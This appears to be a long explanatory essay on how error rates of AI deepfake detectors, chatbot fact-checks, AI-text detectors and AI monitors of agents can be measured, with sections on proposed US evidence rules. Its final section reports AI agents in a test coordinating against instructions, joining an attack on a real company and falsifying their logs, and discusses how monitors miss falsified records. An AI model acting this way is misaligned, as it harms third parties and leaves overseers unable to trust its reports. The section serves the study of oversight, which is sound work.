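Five pictures also aren't enough to establish an error rate. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, someone checking pictures at random would have to check about 170,000 to find five wrong flags. But politicians and their opponents can check as many pictures as they like and report only the surprising results, so even a very reliable detector could produce five such cases. Any rate measured before Google's update may no longer apply. If the update made the detector less likely to report a watermark, it may also have increased the number of missed fakes.

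### Real news pictures called fake

General-purpose chatbots have made more obvious mistakes about news images. In March 2026, rumours spread that an Iranian strike had killed Benjamin Netanyahu. On 15 March he posted a video of himself in a Jerusalem café, holding up both hands because people had claimed to see six fingers in an earlier recording. NDTV (2026) reported that a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about the café video and was told the video was "100 per cent sure" to be a deepfake.

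Grok's reply gave two reasons: that nobody had reported such an event, and that the original post had described the video as unreleased AI technology. Neither concerned anything visible in the video, and the first would count against almost any new recording. When a model searches the internet for information about a genuine recording that is a few hours old, it may find only rumours.

People settled the dispute over the video by ordinary means. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) matched the beams and shelves in the video with footage of the café from September 2025. The café had also posted its own pictures of the visit. A screen on the counter showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had claimed. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of harm involving AI, Reuters verified the video's location and date.

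Specialist detection was less decisive. Tuquero reports that the detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI, while two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results. In *What's real anymore?*, a report for the news agency AFP, Chopra (2026) notes that other tools contradicted Hive's 96.9% verdict. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that blurred the background misled Hive.

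Grok had made a similar mistake a week earlier about a large fire near Glasgow Central Station. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly called a genuine photograph of the fire AI-generated. Full Fact located the street in the photograph and matched its details to other images of the fire. When asked about a video of the same fire, Grok repeated the false caption's claim that it showed Tel Aviv.

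A picture's origin can be as important as whether AI made it. *Grok, is that Gaza?*, an AFP report carried by Arab News in August 2025, describes a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza taken by AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa. Grok wrongly said it was taken in Yemen years earlier. Nobody had called the picture AI-generated, but for someone using it as evidence of hunger in Gaza, Grok's mistake had much the same effect as that label would. An error count limited to "AI-generated" verdicts would leave this case out.

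It would also leave out most of the opposite mistakes. Chopra writes that AFP published more than 500 debunks of false information about the war, and that AI featured in only a fifth to a quarter of them. Even a perfect detector of AI images would have been no help with at least three-quarters of these falsehoods, many of which probably involved other kinds of deception, such as old footage or invented claims.

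Trained detectors also fail on war photographs. When Blachez and colleagues ran 15 unaltered photographs through five detectors, the detectors wrongly labeled them as fake in 10 of 75 verdicts. ScamAI made six of these errors, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made none. The researchers then used AI to change what each photograph showed, for example by adding smoke to a nuclear site. AI or Not caught all 15 altered versions, ZeroGPT caught 14 and ScamAI 12, but Sightengine caught only five.

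A person who wants to dismiss a genuine picture can try every tool and show only the result they like. ScamAI wrongly flagged six of the 15 photographs and the other tools made four more false calls between them, so six to ten photographs (40% to 67%) were flagged by at least one tool. The share would presumably be higher with the dozens of detectors available online. This increases the liar's dividend, and a screenshot of one verdict is poor evidence unless the person presenting it also says which other tools they tried.

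Some accusations only imitate the language of a detector. In March 2026 an X account claimed that a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran showed "digital manipulation", citing a uniform noise texture among other things. The newspaper defended the picture, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*. Chopra treats the accusation as false and describes heatmaps and similar images that people circulate to cast doubt on real evidence. Readers can't easily tell such images from the output of a tested system.

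### AI-text detectors in universities

Universities have used detectors on far more people than newsrooms have, usually with less evidence to check the results against. A newsroom can sometimes compare a photograph with the original file or find a second witness, but a university often has only the student's word about who wrote an essay.

The early detectors were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that identified 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones in the company's own evaluation. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors called 61% of the essays AI-generated, and all seven flagged the same 18.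 They made few such errors on essays by American eighth-graders.

Many of those detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, so their writing, like much AI text, is easy to predict. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate of false "fake" calls fell to about 12%.

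The 61% figure is out of date because newer commercial detectors do much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open one on 1,992 human passages and on AI versions of them. The best, Pangram, had error rates near zero and was the only one to wrongly flag fewer than 0.5% of human passages without missing many AI texts. The open detector wrongly flagged a large share of the human passages. However, the passages came from sources such as news articles, novels, reviews and résumés, not from students. Even if a detector flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, its true rate of false flags could still be about 0.15%.

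A 2025 competition had less strict requirements. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan and colleagues report that several entrants caught over 99% of the AI texts in a large benchmark while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones. This is an impressive research result, but a university using that threshold on 75,000 human-written papers would wrongly flag 3,750 of them.

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector in 2023. The company said the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents as more than 20% AI-written, and that it accepted missing about 15% of AI writing to keep that rate low. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that a 1% error rate would have meant wrongly flagging about 750 of them.

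At a 1% false positive rate, a student who writes 40 honest papers during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a style that triggers the detector once is likely to do so again. Fewer students would then be wrongly flagged, but some of them would be flagged several times, and a disciplinary panel might treat the repeated flags as confirmation of cheating.

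Other universities also dropped the detector after using it for longer. In October 2025 Australia's ABC News reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said these figures were substantially overstated and that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It had stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. Curtin University, also in Australia, announced that it would switch off the same detector from January 2026.

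That quarter doesn't measure the detector's error rate. Some referrals may have started with a lecturer's suspicion instead of a detector. A dismissal may mean only that the university couldn't prove its case, and a student who admitted misconduct may have done so to end the matter. The figure also leaves out every honest paper that the detector accepted.

### Why case reports cannot give an error rate

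Suppose a verifier flags 1,000 items as fake, people contest 50 of those verdicts, and 40 of the 50 prove wrong. The error rate among contested verdicts is 80%, which probably overstates the rate among all flags, because people with genuine items have more reason to object. The 40 proven errors are 4% of all flags. That is a minimum error rate, because some of the 950 uncontested items may also be genuine but belong to people who lacked the time, money or proof to object.

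The rate of false "fake" calls is the number of genuine items flagged as fake divided by the number of genuine items checked. Neither figure is this rate, and the reports give only a minimum for the number flagged and nothing for the number checked. The table shows four situations that would each produce 50 objections and 40 proven errors. For simplicity, the verifier misses no fakes in any of them.

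| Items checked | Wrong flags among the 1,000 | Genuine items checked | Rate of false "fake" calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 99,040 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 800 | 99,800 | 0.8% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1,040 | 3.8% |
| 2,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 44% |

The highest rate is about 1,100 times the lowest. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If doctors biopsy only patients with positive scans, they learn little about the patients whose scans missed the disease. Missed fakes are even harder to find from complaints than genuine pictures wrongly flagged as fake, because a forger whose picture has passed has no reason to complain.

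Journalists' findings have the same limitation. Full Fact (2026) reports that several chatbots gave its staff misinformation in response to questions about fake content and false claims circulating online. To calculate an error rate, we would also need the number of questions asked, since 20 wrong answers would be much more alarming out of 100 questions than out of 10,000. Questions that fact-checkers ask in their work are still better evidence than viral failures, which people share because the answers were wrong. The AI Incident Database includes Grok's verdict on the café video but by design excludes cases where Grok correctly identified a real video as real.

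Case reports still have other uses. One confirmed false positive disproves a claim that a tool never flags genuine items. Several similar cases can show where to test, as the blurred background in the café video does. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) relays reports that music detectors wrongly flag electronic music, including recordings from the 1980s, more than other genres. The reports contain no rates, but anyone testing such a detector should include plenty of music made with synthesisers and drum machines.

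### Random audits

An organisation can measure its verifier's error rates by investigating a random sample of items, whether or not anyone has complained about them. The sample has to include accepted items as well as flagged ones, because the accepted items include the missed fakes and most of the genuine items.

Suppose an insurer's verifier checks 100,000 photographs, flags 1,000 and accepts 99,000. Investigators take a random sample of 200 flagged photographs and find that 60 (30%) are genuine. They also sample 1,000 accepted photographs and find five fakes (0.5%). Applying these rates to all the flagged and accepted photographs gives estimates for the full error table.

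| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake items | 700 | 495 | 1,195 |
| Genuine items | 300 | 98,505 | 98,805 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The detector wrongly calls 300 of 98,805 authentic items fake (0.3%) and misses 495 of 1,195 fakes (41%). The audit also shows that about 1.2% of items are fake. The insurer needs this base rate to apply Bayes' rule and could not have learned it from a benchmark.

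The rate of false "fake" calls is known more precisely than the missed-fake rate. Allowing for chance in the sample of flagged items, the rate of false "fake" calls is between about 0.24% and 0.37%. But five fakes in 1,000 accepted photographs could reflect a true share from 0.16% to 1.2%, so the missed-fake rate could be anywhere from 19% to 62%. To narrow this range without thousands more investigations, the insurer can sample more heavily from photographs that scored just below the threshold, where missed fakes are more likely. It then has to weight each result by the number of photographs it represents. It should still sample some photographs with very low scores, because a good forgery may receive one.

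Investigators need to establish the truth without relying on the detector. They can ask for the original file, inspect the damaged car or speak to a witness, and they shouldn't know the detector's verdict while doing so. If they only run a second detector, they will miss the fakes that both detectors accept.

Some photographs will remain unresolved, and the insurer should report them separately. If 60 of the 200 flagged photographs proved genuine and another 20 are unresolved, the share of wrong flags is between 30% and 40%, which is still informative. The same number of unresolved photographs among the 1,000 accepted ones creates far more uncertainty, because if all 20 are fake, the estimated missed-fake rate rises from 41% to 78%.

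An audit also burdens honest customers, since most of the 1,000 whose photographs were accepted have done nothing to invite an investigation. The insurer can reduce the burden by auditing before it pays, when an inspection is easiest, and by promising not to treat a customer's failure to produce an original as evidence of fraud. If the insurer instead puts mock items in the ordinary queue, it already knows which are fake, but they may not resemble what real forgers submit.

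Outsiders can't audit a chatbot this way because they don't have its records. Google and xAI could draw a random sample of the times users asked whether a picture was real, have fact-checkers investigate each case, and publish the results, including how many cases nobody could resolve.

For student essays, even a well-run audit may leave too many cases unresolved. Drafts, a document's editing history or a conversation with the student can help, but often none is conclusive. A university can still measure false "fake" calls on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since people wrote nearly all of them without a tool like it. If a detector flagged none of 75,000 old essays, the upper bound on its rate of false "fake" calls would be 0.004%, at least for essays like those. This test requires that the developer didn't train the detector on the same essays, and students' writing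 may have changed since then. The university also can't use old essays to measure how much AI writing the detector misses.

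## What courts ask for before admitting an AI system's verdict

In an American federal court, a judge must first decide whether the jury may hear an AI system's verdict on a disputed item. This decision is separate from whether the item is authentic. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for the item itself. The party offering a recording, for example, needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is, and testimony from a witness who recognises the voices is usually enough. An expert who wants to testify that an AI system judged the recording fake has to meet the stricter Rule 702, so the jury might hear the recording but not the verdict. The jury would then have to judge the recording's authenticity without the verdict.

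### Daubert and Rule 702

Judges apply Rule 702 using *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Until then, many courts had followed a 1923 ruling on an early lie detector and admitted a scientific technique only if experts in the field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court made general acceptance one of five factors. The others are whether anyone can test the technique and has done so, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its "known or potential" error rate, and whether there are standards for using it.

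The Court set no maximum error rate. It also called the inquiry flexible, so a technique can do badly on one factor and still be admitted. To illustrate the error-rate factor, it cited a case in which an appeals court had looked at studies of how often speaker identification from voice spectrograms was wrong.

A single error rate for an AI verifier can badly mislead a judge. A lawyer could truthfully say that F3Net was wrong on only 11% of the political images in Lin and colleagues' test, although it called every genuine image fake. A judge needs to know both how often the verifier calls genuine evidence fake and how often it calls fake evidence genuine. If the test found no errors, the judge also needs an upper bound on the error rate. Daubert's reference to a "known or potential" rate of error seems to leave room for such a bound. Tamim and Khan compared three text watermarks with the Daubert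 factors, and all three failed the error-rate factor.

Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the text needed changing because many courts had treated the requirements as matters of weight, letting the jury hear the expert and decide how much to believe.

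The "more likely than not" standard in Rule 702 applies to the reliability of the method and its application, not to the truth of the conclusion, so a verdict can satisfy the rule and still probably be wrong. For example, a judge might well find a verifier with a likelihood ratio of 45 reliable, but if only 1% of the items it checks are fake, 69% of its "fake" verdicts are mistaken.

### Proposed Rule 707

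Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so a party may be able to avoid it by offering an AI system's output without an expert. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. A witness could similarly tell the jury that Gemini had called a photograph fake. Bellin looks for a solution in the rule against hearsay, which restricts second-hand statements. Furman's committee thought that rule probably would not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

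The committee proposed a new Rule 707 instead, and the judiciary published it for comment in August 2025. It covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. Such evidence would have to meet the four requirements that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments.

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and two hearings. Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) hearing papers wanted separate standards for machines, because Rule 702 uses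 "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The committee was concerned that the same AI output would then face different requirements depending on whether it was presented with an expert.

The Washington Legal Foundation asked the committee to reject the rule, warning in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that it would "open the door to more unreliable testimony, not less". The worry is understandable, since a rule on how to admit AI output without an expert could encourage parties to do without one. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the proposal, arguing in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often works like expert testimony, so parties should not be able to use it to escape the safeguards that apply to experts.

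The committee's May 2026 redraft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", added a duty to warn the other side, and kept the four requirements. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but the judge could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". A draft note lists what judges would usually consider, and the table applies each point to an AI verifier.

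| What the judge would consider | What this could mean for an AI verifier |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs are good enough, including the training data | A detector trained on sharp portraits is a poor fit for a blurred phone video |
| Whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances | The test should include the same kind of file, compression and likely forgery |
| What records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce the output | The user should save the model version, settings and prompt, since Gemini gave three answers about one file |
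| Whether independent groups have evaluated the system, and whether they and the other side have access to it | Error rates for an anonymous product, like those in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, do not help |
| Whether the other side knows enough about how and why the system works | The other side should get the threshold, how the developer chose it, and the counts for both kinds of error |

These are sensible questions, but the draft refers only to "a low rate of error" without giving a figure. One figure would hardly suit every use of AI, but the committee could have told judges to ask for both error rates.

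### Whether validation tests could replace an expert

Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case. Others thought this too strict, because unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable, and future systems might even be "self-validating". The redraft is a compromise. The committee expects that a party will ordinarily be unable to meet the requirements without an expert, but it accepts that convincing validation tests and objective studies might be enough.

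Tests are clearly better evidence of a detector's error rate than its developer's testimony. A developer can describe how the detector was trained but usually can't explain why it gave a particular photograph a score of 0.97, and the developer's confidence in the product is no substitute for counting its mistakes. PCAST made the same argument about fingerprint examiners' experience. It would be odd for a court to admit an untested detector on the strength of persuasive expert testimony while excluding a well-tested one whose reasoning no expert could explain.

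But a person has to judge whether a test report applies to the disputed item. Suppose testers measured a detector's error rates on original phone videos, and the item in court is a screen recording of a video call. Someone has to judge whether that difference matters and answer the other side's questions about it. PCAST calls this validity as applied, and it corresponds to the fourth requirement in the redraft. The most useful expert may therefore be someone who knows the validation tests well, even if they have never built a detector.

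The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules seems to have moved in this direction. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) suggested that a party could make up for an unexplainable result by showing how the machine learned and proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. The May 2026 note has almost the same sentence but adds that the party should do this "through an expert". Since most trained detectors can't explain their scores, the exception for tests alone may rarely help a party that wants to use a detector.

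Even a reliable system creates a problem at trial if no expert presents its output, because the jury can't see the system cross-examined. The note suggests that the other side could point to the system's earlier inconsistencies, and that the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. With a chatbot, repeating the question would be an easy way to look for inconsistencies.

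### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

The committee's other draft concerns the disputed item itself. Rule 901(c) would apply when one party claims that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly. It would work as follows:

1. The challenger gives the other side reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge excuses this.
2. The challenger presents enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
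3. If the challenger fails, the usual low standard still applies. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item has to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.
4. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still attack it in front of the jury.

At the third step, a witness who vouches for the item would ordinarily not be enough, because a convincing fake can fool a witness. This reasoning is more convincing for a witness who only recognises a voice than for one who filmed the event and has kept the phone ever since.

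Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much an AI verifier's verdict could help a challenger. With a likelihood ratio of 45, a "fake" verdict makes forgery more likely than not only if the prior is above 1 in 46, or about 2.2%. With a ratio of 5, like that of the detector in Ali's error table, the prior would have to be above one in six. If the ratio is 45 and the prior is 5%, the verdict raises the probability of a fake to 70%. To bring it back below 50%, the party offering the recording needs evidence that is at least 2.4 times as probable if the recording is genuine than if it is fake. The original file might easily provide that. At the second step, though, the judge only asks what a reasonable jury could find, so the challenger doesn't have to convince the judge of a particular prior.

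It is unclear whether the verifier's verdict would have to satisfy Rule 702 to count at the second step. Except for the rules on privilege, the evidence rules do not bind a judge deciding a preliminary question, so a judge might consider a verdict that the jury could not hear. That would weaken the draft's protection against unfounded claims, because a challenger could try several detectors and show the judge only the one that classified the item as fake. Judges could reduce this risk by requiring the challenger to disclose every tool they tried.

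*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a September memo by Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules. Capra lists eight facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, the absence of the original, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. None of the eight is a detector's verdict. Some are also common among genuine files, since messaging apps strip metadata and people lose old phones. A judge should therefore consider how much more often each fact occurs with fakes than with genuine items, as with a detector's verdict.

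The draft's 50% cutoff at the third step suits disputes in which the two errors are equally harmful. The draft would apply the same cutoff to a prosecutor's recording of a confession and a defendant's recording that supports an alibi, although a rule based on the harm from each error would set different cutoffs for them.

### Protection against false claims of fakery

Even without Rule 901(c), judges have some power to stop lawyers from casting doubt on all recordings. Furman cites a 2019 appeals court decision that upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In a 2021 case against the city of Troy, New York, a federal court overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

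Canada is relying on its existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises new guidance that judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

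These rules handle the liar's dividend better than they handle good forgeries. A challenger who correctly suspects a fake may have no evidence yet, particularly if the other side holds the original file. Making the second step harder would stop more false claims but also let in more fakes.

### The October 2026 meeting

The committee postponed both AI rules in May 2026 to hear from technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that Rule 707 was by then more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

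The committee met in Boston on 15 October. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told it that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. She also said that each company has its own watermark and that watermarks will never be completely reliable. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both have worked on provenance records or watermarks, the main alternative to detectors, which gives them expertise but also a professional interest. Anderson's prediction may prove right for images without a watermark, but it does not remove the need to measure error rates, because people will keep offering detectors' verdicts in court whether or not the detectors work.

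The committee also had little evidence of an urgent problem. In a January survey of federal judges, 931 responded (45%), and only 15 reported that a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey covered only challenges that judges remembered, so it missed any fakes that nobody noticed. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material had led to a federal indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

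Neither rule appears to have advanced since the meeting. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, Rule 702 applies to an expert who uses an AI verifier, Rule 901 applies to the disputed item, and the gap for AI output offered without an expert remains.

### A case decided without a detector

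In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs represented themselves and submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was monotone and disjointed, that her face was fuzzy and lacked emotion, and that her expressions repeated every few seconds. The same woman appeared in another video that seemed authentic. The judge also considered the files' metadata and did not believe the plaintiffs' explanations. In September 2025 she found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes as real evidence and dismissed the whole case.

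The judge did not rely on an AI detector, so she never had to decide whether one was reliable enough. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected the use of AI but not proved it. She refused in November 2025.

The decision looks reasonable, because several kinds of evidence pointed the same way. But judges also make mistakes when they assess video by eye, and nobody had measured how often this judge did. Lay people in the Montreal experiment sometimes took ordinary flaws for signs of forgery, and a bad internet connection can freeze a face or flatten a voice. Better generators will leave fewer visible flaws, so a judge who relies on spotting flaws will miss more fakes. Wrongly dismissing a whole case does much more harm than wrongly excluding one video, so under the cost rule, dismissal should require more certainty.

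### Validation before casework in England and Wales

American judges usually examine a method only after someone has used it on the evidence in dispute. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code of practice, in force since October 2023, requires laboratories and police units to validate their methods before using them in criminal cases. The code applies to the forensic activities it specifies, including some digital work.

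A unit first sets out what the users of its results need and what could go wrong. It then decides which test results would be acceptable, plans and runs the tests, compares the results with those criteria and writes a report. It can use the method in casework only after completing this process. If another laboratory has already validated the method, the unit still has to show that the method works when its own staff use it.

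A police unit might require that an AI verifier wrongly label fewer than 0.5% of genuine phone and doorbell-camera recordings as fake. By the rule of three, to show this with 95% confidence, the unit would need to test about 600 independent genuine recordings and have the verifier label none of them fake. The unit would have to set the limit before testing, so that it could not see a disappointing result and then decide that 2% was good enough.

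The code does not set one maximum error rate for all methods, so a unit could choose a criterion that is too lenient. The unit may also run the validation itself, whereas PCAST wanted testers with no stake in the outcome. Many activities do, however, also require outside accreditation. A breach of the code does not automatically make a unit's evidence inadmissible, but a court may take it into account. Private insurers and universities deciding their own disputes are outside the system.

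A unit's validation of an AI verifier covers only the version tested, so the unit should repeat the validation whenever the provider updates the model.

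## AI judges that oversee other AI systems

An AI agent that works on a task for hours leaves a log of its commands, its test results, the sources it cited and a report on what it did. People can read only a small part of this, so companies have other AI models read it and judge whether the agent did what it claimed and whether anything went wrong. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one leading AI agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes such monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, as the main oversight of the agents AI companies use in-house.

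AI monitors can clear an agent that misbehaved or accuse one that did nothing wrong. The rates of both errors are mostly unknown. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Judging quality and judging authenticity

Most research on AI judges concerns quality, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better, rather than authenticity. Suppose an agent reports that it fixed a fault in a program and that all 40 tests passed. A judge of quality has to decide whether the fix is good, while a judge of authenticity has to decide whether the 40 tests ran, whether the results shown came from them, and whether anyone changed the log afterwards. A log can be honest or falsified whether the work it describes is good or bad, so a judge's accuracy on quality is a poor guide to its accuracy on authenticity.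 Similarly, a quoted passage may support a claim even though the agent made the passage up, and a judge that doesn't open the source won't detect this.

Agents have already falsified their logs. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test with agents that were supposed to work separately. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. METR received about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. That figure excludes any falsification METR did not detect.

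The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their message classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's automatic scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. Merging them was reasonable for a chart of the behavior in the transcripts, but anyone deciding which logs to trust would need the distinction.

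No published study appears to report both how often an AI judge accepts falsified logs and how often it rejects genuine ones, measured on a large set of both. The established methods for checking AI judges come from research on judging quality, and only some of them also work for judging authenticity.

### Checking a judge against human labels

Evaluators usually check an AI judge by having people label a sample of cases and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the problem that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the judge clears. If the judge is looking for fakes, the share of fakes it misses is 1 minus the sensitivity, and the share of authentic items it calls fake is 1 minus the specificity.

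Researchers often skip this step and report the raw share of cases that a judge marked one way or the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how misleading this can be in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They consider a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. On average, this judge will give a score of 60% to a model that is right 50% of the time, and 84% to a model that is right 90% of the time. The two kinds of error cancel out only when the model is right 75% of the time.

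The correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. For misconduct by AI agents, let t be the true share of logs that contain misconduct. The judge flags a share of them equal to the sensitivity, and it also flags a share of the innocent logs equal to 1 minus the specificity:

observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives:

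observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula requires the sum of sensitivity and specificity to be more than 1, since otherwise the judge is no better than guessing.

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of logs. The true rate is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. In 10,000 logs, there would be about 260 real cases. The judge would correctly flag 208 of them and wrongly flag 292 of the other 9,740 logs, for a total of 500 flags. If its specificity is really 95%, false positives alone would account for all 500 flags, and the estimated true rate would be zero.

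| Specificity | Estimated true rate when the judge flags 5% of logs |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% |
| 98% | 3.8% |
| 97% | 2.6% |
| 96% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 0% |

Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. With specificity at 97%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.5%. If specificity is below 95%, the formula gives a negative rate, which means that chance has distorted one of the inputs or that the labelled logs don't resemble the rest.

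### How many labels the correction needs

A small labelled sample is not enough to distinguish a specificity of 97% from one of 95%. If the judge wrongly flags six of 200 logs that people labelled innocent, its measured specificity is 97%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 93.6% to 98.9%. The true rate of misconduct could then be anywhere from zero to 4.9%.

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for chance both in the cases judged and in the labelled sample. AI judges are cheap to run, so the first source of uncertainty can become negligible. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately:

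[(1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of innocent and real cases that people have labelled. With 200 of each, the estimate in the example is 2.6% plus or minus about 3 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the innocent cases, because their term is about 250 times the other one. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling a few cases of each kind, for example ten, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining effort. In this example the best division is about 16 innocent logs for every log with misconduct. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 1,800 innocent logs.

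This helps because real misconduct is hard to collect. The labelled sample may also contain a much larger share of misconduct than the company's ordinary logs, because the formula uses each error rate separately. But sensitivity and specificity must be the same in the sample and the logs, and they can easily differ. For example, a judge may clear nearly every log of routine office work but flag many logs of legitimate security testing, where permitted actions look like an attack.

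### Errors in the labels and leniency towards relatives

Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth and leave disagreement between people for later work. Their correction therefore reproduces the labellers' mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 logs contain misconduct, and the judge flags 45 of these and no innocent ones. The labellers overlook 10 of the 50, and the judge catches 9 of those 10. Checked against the labels, these nine count as false alarms, so the judge's specificity appears to be 99.1% when it is really 100%. The corrected misconduct rate is 4%, the same as the labellers' rate. The true rate is 5%, so the judge's uncorrected rate of 4.5% was closer.

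A worse problem arises when a log is falsified well enough to deceive both the labeller and the judge. Both mark it as genuine, so the comparison counts the judge's verdict as correct. Human labels are a reasonable standard for an answer's quality if people can judge it by reading, but they are a poor standard for authenticity because the labeller sees the same false record as the judge. Testers need to know independently what happened, either because they altered the log themselves or because they have another record that the agent could not reach. Relabelling by a second person doesn't solve this, though it reveals careless or ambiguous labels, as it did in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

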